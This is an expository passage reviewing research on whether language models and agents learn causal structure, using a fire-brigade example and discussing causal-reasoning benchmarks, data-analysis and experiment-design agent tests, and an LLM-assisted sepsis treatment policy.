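The helpful-brigade and harmful-brigade models described earlier assign the same probability to every record in the log, so predicting that log better gives no reason to prefer the true one. Some people expect scale to solve the problem, because the true causes should give the most compact description of varied data. Here, scale could help only if the added data included evidence that separates the two models, such as a fire report that records how high the flames were before anyone phoned.

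### What robust behaviour implies

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent can adapt to enough changes in its environment only if it has learned the environment's causal structure. Their agent makes a single decision and knows what has changed. Each change sets a variable to some value or transforms it by a fixed rule, and may occur only with a certain probability. If the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for everything that influences its reward. If it falls slightly short of the optimum, the reconstruction has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links.

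The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an insurer's program has to guess whether the next fire will be large, and earns a point if it is right. Normally 20 percent of fires are large, so it guesses "small". Now suppose an arsonist will make the next fire large with probability p, and the program knows p. The chance of a large fire is

p + (1 − p) × 0.2

which passes one half at p = 0.375. Someone who sees the guess switch there can work backwards to the 0.2. Similar experiments reveal the direction of a cause. If someone changes the size of a fire, a good guess about the damage should change. If someone alters the damage afterwards, a good guess about the original size should not.

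The theorem has exceptions for finely balanced environments, and it requires that the best decision depend on how the environment behaves. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, so it covers the insurer's guess but not a call to the brigade. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended to decisions that do affect the environment. By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent can be optimal for immediate rewards without learning how its actions change the world. In the fire example, a town that always calls the brigade gets the best result without knowing how much the brigade helps.

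The theorem doesn't show that any existing language model is this robust, or that ordinary training would make one so. It even gives the pessimists some support. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't determine the causes, no training method can produce an agent that adapts to all these changes from those data alone. The town's log without fire sizes is an example of such data.

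### Learning to experiment by watching

A model might not need to learn the causes in advance if it has learned how to find them. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) argues that a system trained only on recordings can learn to experiment first and then use the results, provided it can act after training.

Suppose the recordings follow an inspector who visits unfamiliar towns. For each of the first hundred fires in a town, she tosses a coin to decide whether to call the brigade. She then compares the damage and adopts whichever action led to less of it. A system that imitates her can do the same in a new town, even if the brigade makes fires worse there and the recordings don't contain the right answer for that town. Imitating her also avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, because her coin tosses give no information about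 hidden features of the fires.

This approach depends on recordings that show experiments and on a chance to experiment later. It gives no way to work out the brigade's effect from the residents' log. The 2023 paper reports that explanations in the training material help, but that confounding remains a problem for passive learners. Its formal argument rests on simplifying assumptions, and it leaves open how well the approach would work in practice without them. It also predicts that models with some practice in acting will develop more robust strategies than models that only watch.

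### Causal questions with the diagram supplied

Early tests posed causal problems in words. In Corr2Cause, from 2023, models had to judge from a list of correlations between variables whether a causal claim followed. Most models of the time did little better than guessing. Models trained on the task improved, but did much worse when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

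CLadder, from the same year, generates yes-or-no questions about associations, interventions and what would have happened otherwise. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that every question supplies the causal diagram and the numbers. CLadder therefore tests whether a model can apply something like the adjustment formula after someone else has worked out that a variable such as fire size matters.

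Language models' scores on causal reasoning questions have risen a lot. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested models on 9,866 newly generated questions. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5 percent and GPT-4 scored 71.0 percent, where guessing gives about 50. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7 percent with reasoning on and 81.4 percent with it off. Invented words and causal claims that contradict common sense made almost no difference. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1 and 95.2 percent on the original question sets with those features, so its accuracy did not come simply from recalling familiar facts.

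But the model may have been using patterns in the questions. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest on crude features such as question length, certain phrases and the order of the numbers, and it scored 87 percent. For questions about the average effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities in the text gives the right answer nearly every time, even when the text contains seven probabilities. Testing for the town's mistake requires questions where the obvious comparison gives the wrong answer.

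Removing the background and the causal diagram from CLadder's questions lowered the accuracy of five recent models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities left them 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the questions on the internet. However, in some of CLadder's diagrams the action has no path to the outcome, so a sound reasoner could answer "no effect" without any numbers, which weakens the evidence from the test without probabilities.

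The researchers also tried CounterBench, a similar set of questions from another group. GPT-5.5 scored about 50 percent with or without reasoning, while the random forest scored 79 percent. Failure to generalise is one explanation. The prompt, which asked for one-word answers, might also have contributed, since the scores are close to chance and the models do well on similar questions.

*CausalFlip* (2026) uses two versions of each question, with opposite causal structures, to try to stop models from answering by matching wording. Even a perfect score on such a test would not show whether a model can work out causes from raw data.

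### Analysing confounded data

Models can now run code on a dataset, but their correct answers can still come from recall rather than analysis. *DSGym* (2026) reports a test in which agents answered questions from three data-analysis benchmarks without the data files. Their performance fell by 86.8 percent on one benchmark, but by only 44.4 and 40.5 percent on the other two.

A well-known randomized experiment found that job training raised earnings in 1978 by $1,794, and statisticians have long used related observational records to test whether their methods can recover that figure. Chou et al. (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, gave a language-model agent only the observational records, but they recognise that here too the model may have memorised the answer. Testing the agent on data altered to have a different true effect would help to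 show whether it had estimated the effect or recalled it.

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, avoid the problem by inventing their test cases. They generate a causal model, simulate data from it and have a language model write a story that matches it. In one example, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation causes erosion. The soil's permeability, which is unmeasured, affects both irrigation and erosion. An agent reads the story, analyses the data with code and either answers or says that the data can't determine the answer. Leban and colleagues ran twelve agents three times on each of two exams.

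Every model could work out the causal diagram from the story almost perfectly, but they differed in how well they recognised what the data could support. On questions marked simply right or wrong, many of which tested this ability, GPT-6 Astra scored 96 percent on the exam designed to resemble real datasets. The others scored between 59 and 81 percent, though Claude Fable 5.1 lost marks because its provider's safety system refused some tasks. On the harder exam, which excluded stories found beforehand to trigger such refusals, Astra scored 90 percent and Fable 85 percent.

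The most common reasoning error was claiming that the data could determine an effect when they couldn't. Models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The mistake usually involved an instrument, such as the irrigation subsidy. An instrument generally gives the effect only for the cases whose treatment it changes. Some of these mistakes may reflect unstated assumptions, since an analyst who assumed that irrigation affects every field equally could defend the estimate.

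These agents did much better than the town's system, which never considered a missing variable, but they had read about the soil in the story. A town's records seldom explain that residents phone when the flames are high, and the exam doesn't test whether a model would think of that by itself. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) uses real datasets and marks the choice of research design separately from the final number, so it can distinguish a bad choice of method from a good method carried out badly.

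### Choosing the experiments

An agent that can intervene can test what causes what, without relying on the log. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, tested whether language models do this. In their main task, the output of a simulated greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward has fallen, and the agent has to find a fix. It can adjust about 25 controls and run 15 experiments. Each experiment either records 400 units as they normally run or changes the controls on a new batch of 400.

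The names are realistic, but the researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so models can't rely on recall. A recommended fix passes if it achieves at least 90 percent of the improvement from the best fix the researchers could find. The table shows the percentage of systems that each of three models fixed, for six of the nine kinds of problem.

| Problem | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
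|---|---|---|---|
| A control's correlation with output points the wrong way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| A correlate of output looks like a cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| The cause is hidden, and only one control reaches it | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| A control improves the reported output but not the true goal | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Two separate causes both need fixing | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

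The first row is closest to the fire example. An agent that followed the records would turn a control down when it should turn it up, just as a town that followed its log would make fewer calls. The models fixed between about two fifths and just over half of these systems. The two GPT models had only 18 attempts each, so their rates of 56 and 39 percent represent 10 and 7 successes.

Chen and colleagues also traced where the investigations stopped. In its first run, Astra individually tested a control that acts on the cause in 94 percent of systems, and tested it in the helpful direction in 89 percent. It tried a complete working fix in only 50 percent, usually because it lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus individually tested a control that acts on the cause in 59 percent of systems, and in the helpful direction in 44 percent. Misleading correlations may explain part of the gap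 between the two models. Once they had tried a working fix, the twelve models recommended it 95 percent of the time. They therefore failed more often at designing the right experiment than at acting on a clear result.

A simple program ranked the controls by their correlation with output and tested the top candidates. It fixed 51 percent of systems, compared with 53 percent for Astra, the best agent, so correlation is a reasonable way to choose what to test.

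In a second task, Chen and colleagues stated the causal question and left the agent to gather the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered up to 90 percent of the main questions correctly, among the best scores, yet it fixed almost none of the failing systems. Answering a stated question is evidently a different ability from deciding what to investigate. Poor record-keeping also caused some failures, because agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Astra could see the full history, the share of systems it both fixed and explained correctly rose from 41 to 56 percent.

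Engineers usually know what the controls of a real system do. These simulated systems are harder than real ones because that knowledge is unavailable, but easier because a failed experiment does no harm.

### A language model that recommends sepsis treatment

A language model can also be one part of a system that learns its values the way earlier systems did. In November 2026, Pei, Bo and colleagues built such a system from the same intensive-care database as the earlier sepsis studies (*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*). Every four hours it chooses one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors.

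1. A small language model reads 20 measurements as text and gives a probability for each combination. The researchers trained it to imitate the doctors' recorded choices.
2. The system draws eight candidates at random from those probabilities.
3. A separate network, the critic, estimates each candidate's long-term value. It learned these values from which patients survived.
4. The system sets aside candidates on which the critic's two estimates disagree strongly, unless that would leave none, and recommends the one with the highest value.
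5. Another language model writes an explanation after the choice is final.

The language model limits which treatments the system can choose from, so the system is less likely to pick one that doctors almost never use. But the critic chooses among those treatments, and it was trained on confounded records.

Suppose the fire log omits fire sizes. A model that imitates the residents proposes calling 26 percent of the time, and the critic values calling at −70.8 and not calling at −15.1. The system then calls only if all eight candidates are "call", which happens with probability 0.26⁸, or about 1 in 48,000. Average damage is 48 thousand per fire, compared with 41.8 thousand if the system followed the imitator. The imitator and the critic both work with the usual actions, so restricting the system to familiar actions gives no protection.

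If the log includes sizes, the same design works well. The critic now rates calling higher than not calling for every fire, and the system calls for 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57 percent of small fires and nearly all large ones. Average damage falls to 25.7 thousand, close to the 24 thousand of always calling. The method therefore depends on whether the 20 measurements capture what the doctors were responding to, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements may not.

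On 500 held-back patients, the system's estimated value was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the doctors, on a scale where survival counts for up to +1 and death for as little as −1. The difference of 0.214 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.091 to 0.300. If we ignore the discount for time, a value of 0.881 would mean that about 6 percent of patients died. In fact 15 percent died, and a fall that large from adjusting two treatments would be remarkable.

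The doubly robust estimate also depends on very few patients. The weights were so uneven that the 500 patients provided about as much information as 1.9 equally weighted ones. One patient had two thirds of the total weight. Fitted Q-evaluation, which doesn't use those weights, also gave the system a higher estimate, 0.685 against 0.567. But an unmeasured factor could bias both estimates and the critic. At a second hospital, the estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval that included zero.

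Early in treatment, the system was more likely to start vasopressors when blood pressure was low and lactate was high. This is reassuring because it means the system didn't simply withhold them from the sickest patients, as some earlier policies did. But it is only weak evidence that the doses are right.

The language model contributed no causal inference that the researchers could measure. When they replaced it with an ordinary network trained to imitate doctors, the critic's selection raised the estimated value by a similar amount. Without the imitation training, the language model scored below the doctors. The written explanations don't show why the critic preferred a treatment, because the model that writes them isn't given the critic's values. Pei and colleagues describe their results as retrospective estimates, "not identified treatment effects", and say that prospective evaluation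 must come before any clinical use.
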